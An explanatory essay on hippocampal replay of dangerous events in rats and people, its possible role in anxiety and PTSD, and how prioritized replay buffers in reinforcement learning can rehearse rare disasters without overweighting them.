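Many cells in a rat's hippocampus, called place cells, fire mainly when the rat is in one particular spot. Researchers implant electrodes and measure how fast each cell fires at each position as the rat runs. Later, when the rat is still or asleep, they use these measurements to work out which position the cells' activity represents.

Suppose cell *i* fires at an average rate of $f_i(x)$ at position *x*, and produces $n_i$ spikes in a window of τ seconds. If the cells fire independently and every position is equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

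$$P(x \mid n) \propto \prod_i f_i(x)^{n_i}\, e^{-\tau f_i(x)}$$

For example, one cell might fire ten times per second at the left end of a track and once per second at the right end, while another does the reverse. If the first cell fires once and the second doesn't fire, the left end is ten times as likely as the right. If the first cell fires twice instead, the left end is a hundred times as likely.

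Pfeiffer (2018), in *The content of hippocampal "replay"*, gives an example in which a rat's position on a 1.8-metre track is decoded from 91 place cells in 20-millisecond windows. While the rat runs, the decoded position follows its real one. During ripples, bursts of fast oscillation lasting 50 to 100 milliseconds, the decoded position can sweep along the track while the rat stands still. The sweep may follow the order the rat ran (forward replay) or the opposite order (reverse replay).

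Cells can also fire in a plausible order by chance. In *The role of experience in prioritizing hippocampal replay*, Huelin Gorriz, Takigawa and Bendor (2023) counted an event as replay only if it lasted at least 100 milliseconds, if overall activity and ripple strength were more than three standard deviations above average, and if its positions were in significantly better order than in three kinds of shuffled data. Each shuffle test still lets through about 5% of random events, so some of the replay researchers count is probably noise.

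The method's electrodes also record only dozens or hundreds of cells, while Pfeiffer notes that tens of thousands may represent a single experience. More importantly here, the decoder's output is always a position. It can show that the hippocampus represented the place where the rat received a shock, but not that it represented the shock itself. The rat may have visited that place many times before the shock.

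### How researchers decode replay in people

Studies of healthy people usually rely on recordings from outside the head. In *Model-based aversive learning in humans is supported by preferential task state reactivation*, Wise, Liu and colleagues (2021) used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. They showed 28 people 14 pictures of everyday objects, each about 64 times in random order, and trained classifiers to recognize the brain's response to each picture. The pictures then represented places on a map that the participants had to navigate. If a classifier detected the pattern for a picture that wasn't on the screen, the researchers inferred that the brain had reactivated that place.

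To find sequences, they checked whether the pattern for one place tended to follow the pattern for the place before it within 200 milliseconds. Their score is the evidence for forward replay minus the evidence for reverse replay, so equal amounts of both give a score of zero. A fall in the score could mean more reverse replay or less forward replay.

Researchers measure replay rather differently in people and rats. The score for people measures a statistical tendency, whereas in rats researchers can count separate events. The score also doesn't come from recording the hippocampus directly. The classifiers relied mostly on sensors over the back and sides of the head, and Wise and colleagues think the classifiers detected visual areas reinstating the pictures, probably in response to the hippocampus.

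### Rats that turned back

The best-known evidence about danger comes from a 2017 experiment by Wu and colleagues. Rats ran on a track that was half dark and half light, and they strongly preferred the dark half. After several sessions, they received shocks at the dark end. Back on the track, they would pause and turn around before reaching that end. During the pauses, replay ran along the path ahead and into the shock zone.

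Replaying the path toward a shock just before going the other way can teach a rat to avoid it. Suppose five squares separate the rat from the shock, and a learner predicts what will happen at each square if it keeps going. For simplicity, suppose each update copies the value of the next square. Replaying the path in reverse carries the bad value back through all five squares in one pass. Replaying it forward takes five passes, because each square is updated before the one after it. Either way, the learner finds out that the path is dangerous without another shock.

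The brain may not need so many passes. In *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays*, Bono, Zannone and colleagues (2023) simulated a network of hippocampal cells that also reproduces the avoidance in Wu's experiment. Because replay compresses a long path into a fraction of a second, their network can link each place directly to the places that come after it, without moving the information back one step at a time.

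Why does replay enter the shock zone at all? Diekmann and Cheng (2023), in *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure facilitates spatial learning*, propose an explanation that doesn't depend on danger. In their model, after the brain has reactivated an experience $e_t$, every stored experience *e* gets the priority

$$R(e \mid e_t) = C(e)\, D(e \mid e_t)\, [1 - I(e)]$$

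*C* is the strength of the experience, which grows with how often it has happened and how often it brought a reward. *D* measures how close the experience is to $e_t$, taking walls into account. *I* is a temporary inhibition that stops replay from repeating the same place, so that it forms a sequence.

They simulated a track of 20 squares, with the shock zone in the last two squares of the dark half. The simulated rat first ran 30 laps, and they adjusted the strengths of its experiences to match how long Wu's rats had spent in each half. It then received one shock and ran nine trials in the light half only. Whenever it stopped at the edge of the dark half, replay tended to enter the dark half and reach the shock zone, because the rat had so much earlier experience there.

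The replay also changed what the simulated rat preferred. In the first five trials, its value estimates favoured moving away from the shock zone only within the dark half. Over the next five, this preference spread to the light half, although there had been no more shocks. The model thus shows how replay can spread avoidance from a single bad event, but Diekmann and Cheng didn't compare the avoidance with what the danger justified, so it's unclear whether replay can spread it too far.

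If Diekmann and Cheng are right about why replay enters the shock zone, Wu's rats weren't necessarily oversampling danger. A machine with uniform replay would also often replay a place where it had spent much of its time. They don't try to explain exactly where replay went or how much of it there was, so the shocks may have had an additional effect. A clearer test would use a shock zone that the rats had visited no more often than the safe places.

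### What people replay after a shock

In the experiment by Wise and colleagues, participants chose between paths through the map of pictures. Each path ended at one of two final pictures, and the chance of a shock at each changed gradually. An icon showed whether the outcome was a shock or safety. To keep the shocks from disturbing the recordings, the researchers waited until the end of each block of 20 trials and then delivered three randomly chosen outcomes. On 28% of trials, participants chose between two other paths that led to the same final pictures, but they never saw the outcomes of these paths. To choose well on these trials, they had to use their knowledge of the map.

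Reverse replay was stronger after a shock icon than after a safety icon, starting about 0.6 seconds after the outcome appeared. This is the study's most direct evidence that danger affects replay, but the effect appeared with only one of the two sets of classifiers the researchers tried at this stage. When they averaged over shock and safety outcomes, they found no evidence of replay. The extra replay also wasn't specific to the path the participant had just chosen, although we might expect it to be if the brain were working out which steps had led to the shock.

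Surprise could explain some of the difference too. Participants were trying to choose the safer path, so shocks were probably less expected than safe outcomes. If the chosen path had a 30% chance of a shock, a shock would differ from the expected value by 0.7 and a safe outcome by 0.3. A brain that prioritized large prediction errors would replay more after shocks even if it treated good and bad surprises alike.

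On average, the extra replay doesn't seem to have made people exaggerate the danger. Wise and colleagues fitted a reinforcement learning model with separate learning rates for outcomes that were better and worse than expected. If shocks had the higher rate, people would overestimate the risk, as a learner does under the unequal-errors rule described earlier. The researchers found no consistent difference between the rates (*t*(27) = 0.85, *P* = 0.40), although earlier studies with similar tasks had. Because the model estimates these rates from people's later choices, the rates should include most of the effect of any replay between choices. But the participants varied, and a study of 28 people could easily miss a small bias.

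### Replaying danger before accepting it

Wise and colleagues' participants tended to replay paths forward while planning, and replay did not differ significantly between the path they then chose and the one they rejected. A separate analysis looked only at the final pictures. On trials with hidden outcomes, people who relied more on the map showed stronger reactivation of the place they were about to choose. Wu's rats, by contrast, had replayed the path to the place they were about to avoid.

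Wise and colleagues suggest that the difference may be between deliberate planning and a quick reaction to a threat. They couldn't settle the matter with this task because people usually rejected the path that seemed more dangerous, so they couldn't separate the effect of danger from the effect of the choice.

McFadyen, Liu and Dolan studied how people chose between staying where they were and taking a path that might lead to a reward or a punishment. According to Medical Xpress' *Replaying outcomes in the brain could predict whether we approach or avoid* (2023), people who chose to take the path tended to replay the route to the outcome they feared. McFadyen describes this as replaying a worst-case scenario.

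So Wu's rats replayed danger before avoiding it, but these people replayed it before approaching. Perhaps the people were checking whether they could accept the worst outcome, or preparing for it. Researchers therefore can't infer from replay of a danger that the animal or person is about to avoid it, let alone that they overestimate it. The link between replay and choice is also only a correlation, and McFadyen told Medical Xpress that human replay is hard to measure reliably, even with machine learning.

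### Danger, reward or surprise?

Events that matter to an animal are often also unexpected. In *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals*, Roscow, Howe and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier evidence of extra replay for rewards, fear and new experiences might reflect prediction errors. They designed an experiment to separate reward from surprise.

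Six rats searched for sugar in a maze with three arms. For the first 15 daily sessions, the arms gave a reward on 75%, 50% and 25% of eligible visits. The researchers then changed the rates for the best and worst arms to 87.5% and 12.5%, and finally swapped those two rates. Once a rat knows the maze, a reward in the worst arm is more surprising than the same reward in the best one.

Roscow and colleagues fitted a Q-learning model to each rat's choices and added simulated replay between sessions. Always replaying the choice with the largest average recent error made the model significantly better at predicting the rat's behaviour, even with a single replay between sessions. Replaying choices at random, or in proportion to their value, didn't significantly improve the predictions. Replaying them in proportion to their error helped a little, though not significantly. When the researchers shuffled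 the order of the trials, no kind of replay improved the predictions, so the advantage seems to come from how the rats learned over time.

The rat model differs from the prioritized replay that Schaul and colleagues designed in an important way. It uses errors only to select a choice, such as going from the middle arm to the best one. It then picks a past trial of that choice, favouring recent trials, whether or not the outcome was surprising. In the terms used earlier, errors affect allocation between groups but not selection within a group. In the driving example, such a learner would replay more road drives than detour drives, but it wouldn't give accidents on the road extra replays for being surprising. The experiment therefore doesn't support the kind of replay that makes a machine exaggerate a rare disaster.

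The researchers also recorded brain activity in three other rats doing the same task, looking for pairs of cells that fired together during the task and again during rest afterwards. In the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning about reward, the most strongly reactivated pairs had fired together more after a less expected reward. Pairs with one cell in the hippocampus and one in the striatum instead reflected how much reward the rat expected as it approached. The evidence for surprise therefore comes from the rats' choices and the striatum, not from hippocampal sequences like those in Wu's experiment.

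Huelin Gorriz and colleagues tested how repetition and familiarity affect replay. Each day, a rat ran 16 laps on one new track and between one and eight laps on another. It rested for two hours, spent about 15 minutes on each track again, and rested for another hour. The table shows the average number of replays in the first 30 minutes of sleep, calculated from the rates the researchers report for 19 sessions with four rats.

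| | Track with 16 laps at first | Track with 1–8 laps at first |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep after the first visit | 56 | 33 |
| Sleep after the second visit | 48 | 66 |

Rats replayed a new track more after running more laps on it (*p* = 0.0002). After the second visit, when they had spent equal time on both tracks, they replayed the less familiar one more (*p* = 0.002). The number of times a rat replayed a track while awake on it best predicted how often it replayed that track in sleep, which suggests that the brain may mark experiences for later replay while they are happening. This is also a correlation, and because the rats were rewarded on every lap, the design can't fully separate the effect of repetition from that of reward or time.

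These results may be compatible with replay that prioritizes prediction errors. A learner that replayed all its experiences equally would also replay a track more often after more laps. As the track became familiar, prediction errors would shrink, and a learner that prioritized them would replay the track less. But Huelin Gorriz and colleagues didn't estimate prediction errors, and Roscow and colleagues didn't test a model in which familiarity sets the priorities, so the two studies don't show whether error or familiarity sets them.

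The less-used track in the table may also have been oversampled. It averaged about 3.6 laps on the first visit, so it got about 9 replays per lap, compared with 3.5 for the other track. Some of this gap could come from false detections, which don't necessarily increase with the number of laps. If the gap is real, the sleeping brain replays rarer experiences disproportionately often, even when nothing dangerous has happened.

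### How brain replay differs from a replay buffer

Hippocampal replay can put together paths that the animal has never taken, whereas a replay buffer returns transitions exactly as the learner stored them. Diekmann and Cheng discuss experiments in which replay followed shortcuts that rats had been prevented from using, and one in which it ran through part of a maze that the rats could see but not enter. The closest machine equivalent is a learner like Pan and colleagues', which generates new transitions from a model of its environment.

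A brain could rehearse a disaster that has never happened. An imagined disaster has no recorded frequency for importance weights to restore, so correcting for its extra replays would need a separate estimate of how likely it is.

The machines discussed so far use each transition they replay to update their value estimates. In the brain, Pfeiffer explains, replay may help store a memory or retrieve one to guide the next action. Some of it may reflect connections that existed before the experience. Disrupting ripples impairs memory, so the events as a group seem to matter, but researchers can't treat each one as a training update. When Wu's rats replayed the path to the shock zone, they may have been learning that the path was dangerous or just remembering it.

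Researchers also know of no brain mechanism that works as an exact importance weight. To offset extra replays of shocks, a brain would need to track how much it had oversampled each event and learn correspondingly less from each replay. The inhibition in Diekmann and Cheng's model doesn't do this, because it changes what comes next in a sequence, not how much the brain learns from it. Huelin Gorriz and colleagues suggest that each replay of a memory may lower its priority for later replay, but this too would change only the sampling.

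### How strong is the evidence for extra replay of danger?

Researchers who study danger have rarely been able to compare an event's share of replay with its share of experience. Wise and colleagues' score doesn't count replays, and the rats in Wu's experiment had spent so much time in the dark half that frequent replay of it could be in proportion to that time.

There is fairly good evidence that replay can represent a path to danger while an animal is deciding what to do. The evidence that a shock increases replay immediately afterwards is weaker, because it comes from one small study in which shocks were probably more surprising than safety. The detailed evidence about replay during later rest or sleep comes from Roscow et al. and Huelin Gorriz et al. Their results don't show that brains prioritize disasters, because their experiments involved only rewards and new places.

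A version of Roscow and colleagues' maze with mild shocks could separate the effects of danger and surprise on replay. The three arms would give a shock on 75%, 50% and 25% of visits, and the rats would need enough reason to keep visiting all of them. Rats should replay the 75% arm most if danger sets the priority, and the 50% arm most if surprise does, because outcomes there are hardest to predict. With a shock counted as 1 and safety as 0, the average size of the prediction error after learning is 0.5 in the 50% arm and 0.375 in the other two. Researchers would also have to compare each arm's replays with its visits, because rats would probably visit the most dangerous arm least.

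## Can replay explain anxiety and post-traumatic stress?

People with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) often relive a terrible event in vivid, unwanted memories and avoid anything that reminds them of it. People with anxiety disorders tend to overestimate threats and may avoid situations long before any danger appears. Both groups resemble a learner that keeps drawing the same accident from its replay buffer. Several models show how replay could produce or prolong such symptoms, but most of the clinical evidence comes from choices, ratings and self-reports, which can't show how often a brain replays an event.

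### Gain and need

In 2018, Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed a theory of which memories a brain should replay, and when. In their theory, the value of replaying a memory is the product of two terms, gain and need. Need is the number of times the learner expects to visit the state in the future, with later visits counting less. Gain is how much the replay improves the learner's choice on each visit, judged by the updated value estimates:

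$$\text{gain} = \sum_a \left[\pi_{\text{new}}(a) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a)\right] Q_{\text{new}}(a)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}(a)$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}(a)$ are the probabilities of choosing action *a* before and after the replay.

Suppose a driver values the road at −1 and the detour at −2, and always takes the route with the higher value. With a learning rate of 0.1, replaying an accident lowers the road's value to −10.9, so the driver switches to the detour. By the new estimates, switching improves each trip from −10.9 to −2, a gain of 8.9. If the driver makes the trip every morning and γ is 0.99 per day, the need is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and the value of the replay is 8.9 × 100 = 890. If the driver is about to move to another city, the need is zero, so the replay has no value, however bad the accident was.

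A second replay would lower the road's value to −19.8. But the driver already takes the detour, so this replay changes no choices and its gain is zero. The basic theory therefore doesn't predict that people will replay a trauma endlessly once they have learned to avoid the danger. Prioritized replay based on TD errors, by contrast, would keep the accident near the top of the ranking, because its error is still about 80 after the second replay.

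The theory doesn't predict that replay will undo the avoidance either. The driver would need to replay 17 uneventful drives before returning to the road, but the theory calculates each replay's gain separately, so the first 16 have none. The calculated gain of 8.9 was also wrong, because the road's true average is −1 and the driver now loses 1 per trip. Mattar and Daw simulated environments without chance outcomes, so bad luck couldn't mislead the learner.

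The theory can explain persistent replay only if something keeps the gain above zero. The driver might still take the road by mistake some mornings, or keep coming across new junctions that resemble the old one. Or the driver might forget the lesson and have to relearn it.

### Replaying bad options to avoid forgetting them

In *Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay*, Antonov, Gagne and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when a learner gradually forgets what it has learned. Their learner chooses actions from stored value estimates. Between trials, it uses a learned map of its environment to recalculate what each action is worth, and it replays an action if the estimated gain is large enough. After each trial, its value estimates drift towards the average reward it has received so far, and its map drifts towards treating every destination as equally likely.

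Suppose the bridge on the road has collapsed, so that the road always gives a reward of −100, while the detour gives −2 on average. If the road's estimated value moves a tenth of the way toward −2 each day, the gap between the two routes' estimates shrinks from 98 to 34 after ten days and to less than 1 after 44 days. Antonov and colleagues' learner doesn't always choose the top-rated action, so a small gap makes mistakes more likely. Replaying the collapsed bridge would restore the gap, so the replay has a gain again.

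Forgetting favours the replay of bad options for three reasons. A competent learner's average reward is close to the value of its best option, so when forgetting pulls estimates towards that average, the best option's estimate hardly changes but bad options look much better than they are. The learner also chooses good options often, which refreshes its memory of them without replay. When forgetting blurs the map, the best option seems to lead to a mixture of good and bad places, so replaying it looks less worthwhile.

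Antonov and colleagues applied the model to an earlier experiment by Eldar and colleagues, in which people moved between eight pictures worth different numbers of points. Recordings of brain activity had suggested that the more flexible planners mostly replayed moves that had just turned out badly, and were then less likely to repeat them. When fitted to each person's choices, the model predicted a measurable amount of replay in 20 people, and significantly more replay of poor moves than of good ones (*p* = 0.013). On average, the simulated replay made the best move about 5% more likely, but it made choices worse in two of the 20, whose maps faded very quickly.

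The replay counts for these 20 people come from the fitted model, not from recordings of their brain activity. The bad options only earned them fewer points, and the study didn't compare anxious people with others.

In this model, replaying a bad option often doesn't exaggerate how bad it is. As in prioritized sweeping, each replay averages over all the places the action might lead, so the estimate is wrong only if the learner's map of where actions lead is wrong. Antonov and colleagues warn that replay can then do harm if people don't realize how unreliable their map has become.

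Forgetting seems to explain replay of everyday mistakes better than it explains PTSD, because people don't easily forget a traumatic event and so have less need to refresh their memory of it. In *Multiple routes to enhanced memory for emotionally relevant events*, Rouhani, Niv and colleagues (2023) review evidence that people remember both threatening and rewarding events better. They attribute this partly to emotional arousal and partly to prediction errors.

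### When safe memories fade faster

Better memory for bad events could still distort expectations if memories of safe events fade. *Selective maintenance of negative memories as a mechanism of spontaneous recovery* (Berwian, Pisupati and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea as an explanation for why fear can return after it seems to have gone.

The analysis covered 213 of the 280 people tested online, after excluding those who had failed sound checks or changed the volume. Participants saw a picture of a moon 16 times and heard a scream after half of these. A picture of a candle was never followed by a scream. The moon then appeared 18 times without a scream, and most people came to expect one less. After about 15 minutes on another task, they saw the moon again, still without a scream. Now 127 of the 213 thought a scream was at least 10 percentage points more likely than they had before the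 break, but only for the moon.

The researchers' model assumes that people sort their experiences into separate causes, such as a dangerous kind of moon and a safe kind. The memory of each cause fades, but danger slows the fading. On each trial, a cause keeps a fraction *d* of its weight:

$$d = \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,\omega\,p$$

In this formula, γ is the basic rate of retention (not a discount factor), *p* is the probability of a scream under that cause, and ω sets how strongly danger protects a memory. Suppose γ is 0.95, ω is 1, and the dangerous cause produces a scream half of the time. The safe cause then keeps 95% of its weight per trial, and the dangerous one keeps 97.5%. The long break counts as 34 trials in the model, after which the safe memory has 17% of its original weight and the dangerous one has 42%. If the two had equal weight before the break, the expected chance of a scream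 rises from 25% to 35% without any new experience.

Across all participants, this model explained the ratings better than one in which all memories fade equally, and better than models based on the salience of screams, recent experience or reduced attention to familiar pictures. But it was significantly better than equal fading for only 62 of the 213 individuals, 45 of whom belonged to the group whose fear had returned. With its fitted settings, the model predicted a return of fear in only about half of that group, so other mechanisms are probably involved.

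The same distortion occurs in a buffer that keeps every accident but discards old uneventful drives. Berwian and colleagues suggest that people maintain bad memories by replaying them, but they didn't measure replay. They also note that they can't tell from their data whether memories of danger are protected from fading or memories of safety fade unusually fast.

The returning fear may not have been a mistake. When the screams came back in the last phase of the experiment, the people whose fear had returned relearned the danger faster than those whose fear had not.

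### When it makes sense to imagine extremes

Replay can also resemble imagination, and a person deciding whether to take the road has time to imagine only a few possible drives. Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and Ming Hsu argued in 2018 that it can be rational to imagine extreme outcomes more often than they happen, because the average depends heavily on them. In their model, a person imagines an outcome *o* with probability

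$$q(o) \propto p(o)\,|u(o) - \bar u|$$

where *p(o)* is the outcome's true probability, *u(o)* is its utility and $\bar u$ is the average utility. The person then gives each imagined outcome a weight of *p(o)/q(o)* and takes the weighted average, dividing by the sum of the weights.

An accident is 99 away from the average cost and has a probability of 0.01, while an uneventful drive is 1 away and has a probability of 0.99. Distance times probability is 0.99 for both, so half of all imagined drives end in an accident. Each imagined accident has a weight of 0.02, and each imagined uneventful drive has a weight of 1.98. The table compares the resulting estimates with those of a person who imagines accidents only 1% of the time. The typical error is the root-mean-square distance from the true cost of 1.

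| Imagined drives | Average estimate, true frequencies | Typical error | Average estimate, half accidents | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 25.5 | 49.5 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

With 20 imagined drives, oversampling accidents cuts the typical error by almost three-quarters and leaves only a small bias. It does much worse with two drives. A quarter of the time, both end in an accident and the person estimates the cost at 100, because weights can't correct a sample that contains only one kind of outcome. Prioritized replay with a batch of one has the same problem. If people instead imagined two drives at their true frequencies, 98% would imagine no accident and estimate the cost at 0.

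A person can have good reason to think about a disaster far more often than it happens, and still overestimate it if they stop thinking too soon. The weights matter even more, because without them the average estimate would be 50 no matter how many drives the person imagined. The argument describes ordinary decisions and applies to extreme gains as well as losses, so it doesn't by itself explain why some people develop an anxiety disorder.

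### What might go wrong in anxiety and PTSD

Gagne, Dayan and Bishop (2018), in *When planning to survive goes wrong*, apply ideas about replay and simulation to anxiety and post-traumatic stress. They review evidence that anxious people simulate very bad future events more often and judge them more likely. This evidence doesn't show which comes first. Repeatedly imagining a crash might make it seem more likely, or a person who already thinks a crash is likely might have more reason to imagine it.

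The explanation of PTSD is more speculative. One hypothesis is that people who relive a trauma have trouble reconciling it with an overly optimistic view of the world. In the driving example, a person who firmly believed the road was safe would change that belief only slightly with each replay. The accident would remain surprising, so a brain that prioritized surprising events would keep replaying it.

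The brain may also have difficulty ending a simulation once it focuses on something bad, and may extend the lesson too widely to situations that resemble those before the trauma. The gain-and-need theory could then explain prolonged replay. If a driver treats every junction like the one before the accident, there is a choice to change at each junction, and together the junctions have a much greater need than the original one. Gagne and colleagues present these as hypotheses to test, not as established causes of PTSD.

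### Expecting to fail at avoiding danger

In *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation*, Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020) derive excessive avoidance without oversampling, from a false belief about one's own future choices.

A learner normally assumes that it will choose the best available action later. This contains the effect of a danger, as when the detour kept an exaggerated risk on the road from lowering the value of the junction below −2. Zorowitz and colleagues replace this assumption with a mixture of the best and worst future actions:

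$$Q_w(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\left[w \max_{a'} Q_w(s',a') + (1-w)\min_{a'} Q_w(s',a')\right]$$

This is the usual calculation when *w* is 1, but when *w* is 0, the learner expects to take the worst possible action at every later step.

Suppose a highway leads to a collapsed bridge, and reaching it gives a reward of -100. Leaving at any exit gives 0, and driving past any exit except the last gives 5 because it brings the driver closer to work. The table shows the undiscounted value of driving past each exit.

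| Position | *w* = 1 | *w* = 0.9 | *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last exit before the bridge | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| One exit earlier | 5 | −5 | −45 |
| Two exits earlier | 10 | 4.5 | −17.5 |
| Three exits earlier | 15 | 9.1 | −3.8 |
| Four exits earlier | 20 | 13.1 | 3.1 |

A driver leaves the highway at the first exit where driving on has a negative value. With *w* at 1, that is the last exit. With *w* at 0.5, the driver leaves three exits too early and gives up 15. All three drivers agree about how bad the bridge is, and all three would in fact leave in time, but the pessimistic ones don't trust themselves to do so.

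If oversampling in replay has made a person overestimate the harm from a danger, that person should be overcautious even in a single choice with no later decisions. Under Zorowitz and colleagues' model, by contrast, excess caution appears only when later choices matter. They cite an experiment by Fung and colleagues in which people had to decide when to flee from a virtual predator. More anxious people fled earlier from slow predators, which left time for later decisions, but not from fast ones, which attacked at once. The model also reproduces the finding that anxious people stop earlier in a game where each pump of a balloon earns money but may burst it.

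*Self-efficacy* is a person's belief that they can cope with a difficult situation. In *Self-Efficacy Effects on Symptom Experiences in Daily Life and Early Treatment Success*, anxiety patients who started with lower self-efficacy were more likely to avoid things in daily life. This fits the model, but avoidance could also lower self-efficacy, because people who avoid a situation never find out that they could have coped with it.

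Laboratory studies haven't consistently found that anxious people learn more strongly from unpleasant events or value them too negatively. The psychiatry researcher Vanessa Brown sees this as another problem for the idea that anxious people simply overlearn danger. She argues that researchers need to understand how anxious people deal with uncertainty.

The two explanations can work together. If a person expects to fail, replay could spread that pessimism back to earlier situations. Zorowitz and colleagues note that these low values could then take a long time to correct, even after therapy has restored the person's confidence. The fear would then depend on replay, even though it began with a mistaken belief about control.

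### Imagining a choice before avoiding it

*Anxiety involves altered planning* (2025) states that clinicians have suggested, but not shown, how anxiety changes planning. It proposes a framework that emphasizes two processes. The first is task construal, or which parts of a problem a person considers. For example, a driver might picture the collapsed bridge and leave out the exits. The second is meta-control, or how a person regulates their own planning, including when to stop. A failure of either could produce avoidance without any change in how often the hippocampus replays past events.

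In *Anxiety sensitivity and intolerance of uncertainty track distinct neurobehavioral dimensions of avoidance*, Berg, Emich and colleagues (2026) studied brain activity while people imagined a choice. They tested 58 people with anxiety disorders, obsessive-compulsive disorder or trauma-related disorders such as PTSD, and 77 people without a psychiatric diagnosis. In the task, a farmer had to choose between two roads to a garden. The short road made a good harvest more likely but led to an electric shock if a ring of a certain size was on the screen. The long road was always safe. Other rings resembled the dangerous one but never led to a shock, so taking the long road when they appeared made a good harvest less likely without preventing a shock.

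Before each choice, participants had to imagine taking each road while a scanner measured their brain activity. The researchers then tested how well the activity patterns predicted whether a person would take the long road. In people who found uncertainty harder to tolerate, patterns in the motor cortex and the intraparietal sulcus predicted their choices less well. In a separate analysis of the first response to each ring, activity in the anterior insula, a region that responds to threats, was more closely related to unnecessary avoidance in patients and in people who feared the sensations of anxiety.

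These results suggest that people can arrive at the same avoidance in different ways. One group's choices were less closely related to activity during simulation, so the results don't support a simple rule that more vivid simulation leads to more avoidance. The task told everyone when to imagine each road, so the results also can't show how often anxious people imagine danger unprompted. The scanner averages activity over seconds, which is too slow to follow replay sequences that last a fraction of a second.

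### Replay, intrusive memories and worry

"Replay" can refer to several different things, so not every repeated thought about danger should be treated as replay. *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state* distinguishes reactivation, in which a pattern of brain activity returns without the stimulus that first caused it, from replay, in which reactivations follow one another in sequence. Either can happen without the person being aware of it.

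An intrusive memory is a conscious experience, often a vivid image or sound from the trauma, that returns against the person's will. Worry is mostly about what might happen, while rumination means repeatedly going over problems or past events. Researchers measure all three mainly by asking people about them. An intrusive memory might involve hippocampal replay, but having one doesn't prove that replay occurred. In Popular Science's *PTSD patients’ brains work differently when recalling traumatic experiences*, the neuroscientist Daniela Schiller said that regions known to be involved in memory weren't activated when patients recalled their trauma. Studying deliberate recall may therefore be a poor way to learn about replay.

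Intrusive memories might also persist because people can't control them well, rather than because the brain gives them high priority. *Altered predictive control during memory suppression in PTSD* (2022) studied how people exposed to the 2015 Paris terrorist attacks tried to suppress memories in the laboratory. Those with PTSD relied excessively on their expectations of further intrusions to control activity in the hippocampus. A model of replay that includes only priorities would leave out this difference in control.

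Worry is more clearly linked to avoidance. In *The role of anxiety and gender in anticipation and avoidance*, adolescents reported each morning what they were most worried about. On days when they worried more, they were more likely to try to avoid the event (*p* = 0.02), but expecting the event to be worse made no significant difference. The link was about as strong in adolescents with an anxiety diagnosis as in others. This is a correlation, and a daunting event could cause both the worry and the attempt to avoid it.

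*Impaired neural replay of inferred relationships in schizophrenia* used MEG to compare replay in people with schizophrenia and healthy people while they rested after a task in which they had to work out the order of objects. The people with schizophrenia showed less replay. This result is not about fear, but it shows that a disorder can be associated with too little replay as well as too much.

Researchers could run a similar comparison for PTSD by teaching people a new sequence that ends in a mild shock and an equally surprising one that ends in a reward, then recording their brain activity at rest. If patients replayed the shock sequence more, that would support the idea that they prioritize danger. But PTSD itself might cause the extra replay, so researchers would also need to test people who are likely to experience trauma, such as emergency service recruits, before it happens, or find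 a way to change replay and see whether symptoms change too.

### What exposure therapy can show

In exposure therapy, a person confronts a feared situation without the expected harm. Berwian and colleagues describe it as the most effective treatment for anxiety disorders. Its success shows that new experience can reduce fear, as we would expect if avoidance had kept the person from getting evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that replay caused the fear. Exposure could just as well work by giving people confidence that they can cope, as it would have to under Zorowitz and colleagues' model.

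Fear often returns after treatment, which suggests that the old memory survives alongside the new one. Berwian and colleagues used their model to simulate three additions to exposure therapy for one participant whose fear had returned: making the participant's beliefs less black-and-white before exposure, adding a reminder of the safe experience afterwards, and spreading the exposures over a longer period. Each reduced the return of fear in the simulation, but the researchers didn't test them on patients or show that any of them works by changing replay.

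van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted memory reactivation to augment treatment in post-traumatic stress disorder*, came closer to an experiment on replay. They played a sound to PTSD patients during treatment and again during deep sleep, to strengthen the memory of the treatment. PsyPost's *Reactivating memories during sleep prompts brain changes linked to PTSD symptom relief* reports that the study had 33 patients, some of whom received a sham version without these cues. The treatment was eye movement desensitization and reprocessing (EMDR), a common therapy for PTSD.

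The sounds increased slow brain waves and bursts of activity called spindles, which researchers associate with the strengthening of memories during sleep. Patients with larger increases tended to see their symptoms fall more. The comparison with the sham version is good evidence that the sounds changed brain activity, but the link to symptoms is a correlation. The sounds were also meant to reactivate the memory of treatment, so the study can't show whether replaying the trauma itself causes PTSD. In the driving example, this amounts to testing whether extra rehearsal of safe drives helps, without testing whether too much rehearsal of the accident caused the problem.

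## How can a learner attend to disasters without exaggerating them?

Sounds played during sleep can steer a person's replay, but only imprecisely. In a machine, designers can choose which transitions the learner replays and how much each one changes its estimates, so they have several ways to let it rehearse an accident often without giving it too much weight in those estimates. These methods correct different errors, and some introduce new ones.

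### Full importance weighting

With beta at 1, the learner draws transition *i* with probability *P(i)* and multiplies its update by 1/(*N* · *P(i)*). The two factors cancel:

$$P(i) \times \frac{1}{N\,P(i)} = \frac{1}{N}$$

Every stored transition then has the same average influence, so minimizing squared loss brings the estimate to the buffer's average. Schaul and colleagues saw a further advantage for neural networks. The learner approaches a surprising outcome in many small steps, whereas one very large step can disrupt its estimates for other states.

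Scaling the weights to keep them from getting too large causes a problem. Suppose the buffer holds the 100 road drives and 4,900 detour drives whose value the learner already has exactly right. If the constant that keeps priorities above zero is one millionth, each detour drive has about 4,000 times the weight of an uneventful road drive. Dividing by the largest weight in the whole buffer would not change the balance point, but it would make every road update about 4,000 times smaller, so the learner would almost stop learning about the road. Dividing by the largest weight in each batch avoids this most of the time, but about 29% of batches of 32 still include a detour drive, which shrinks the road updates in those batches to almost nothing.

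Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof point out that dividing by the batch's largest weight can also break the guarantee. With one road drive per batch, every weight becomes 1, and the road's learned cost is 5.4 even at beta = 1. With two per batch, the learned cost is 1.9, because a batch of two accidents still gets full weight. With four, it is within 4% of the true cost, so the problem matters mainly for very small batches.

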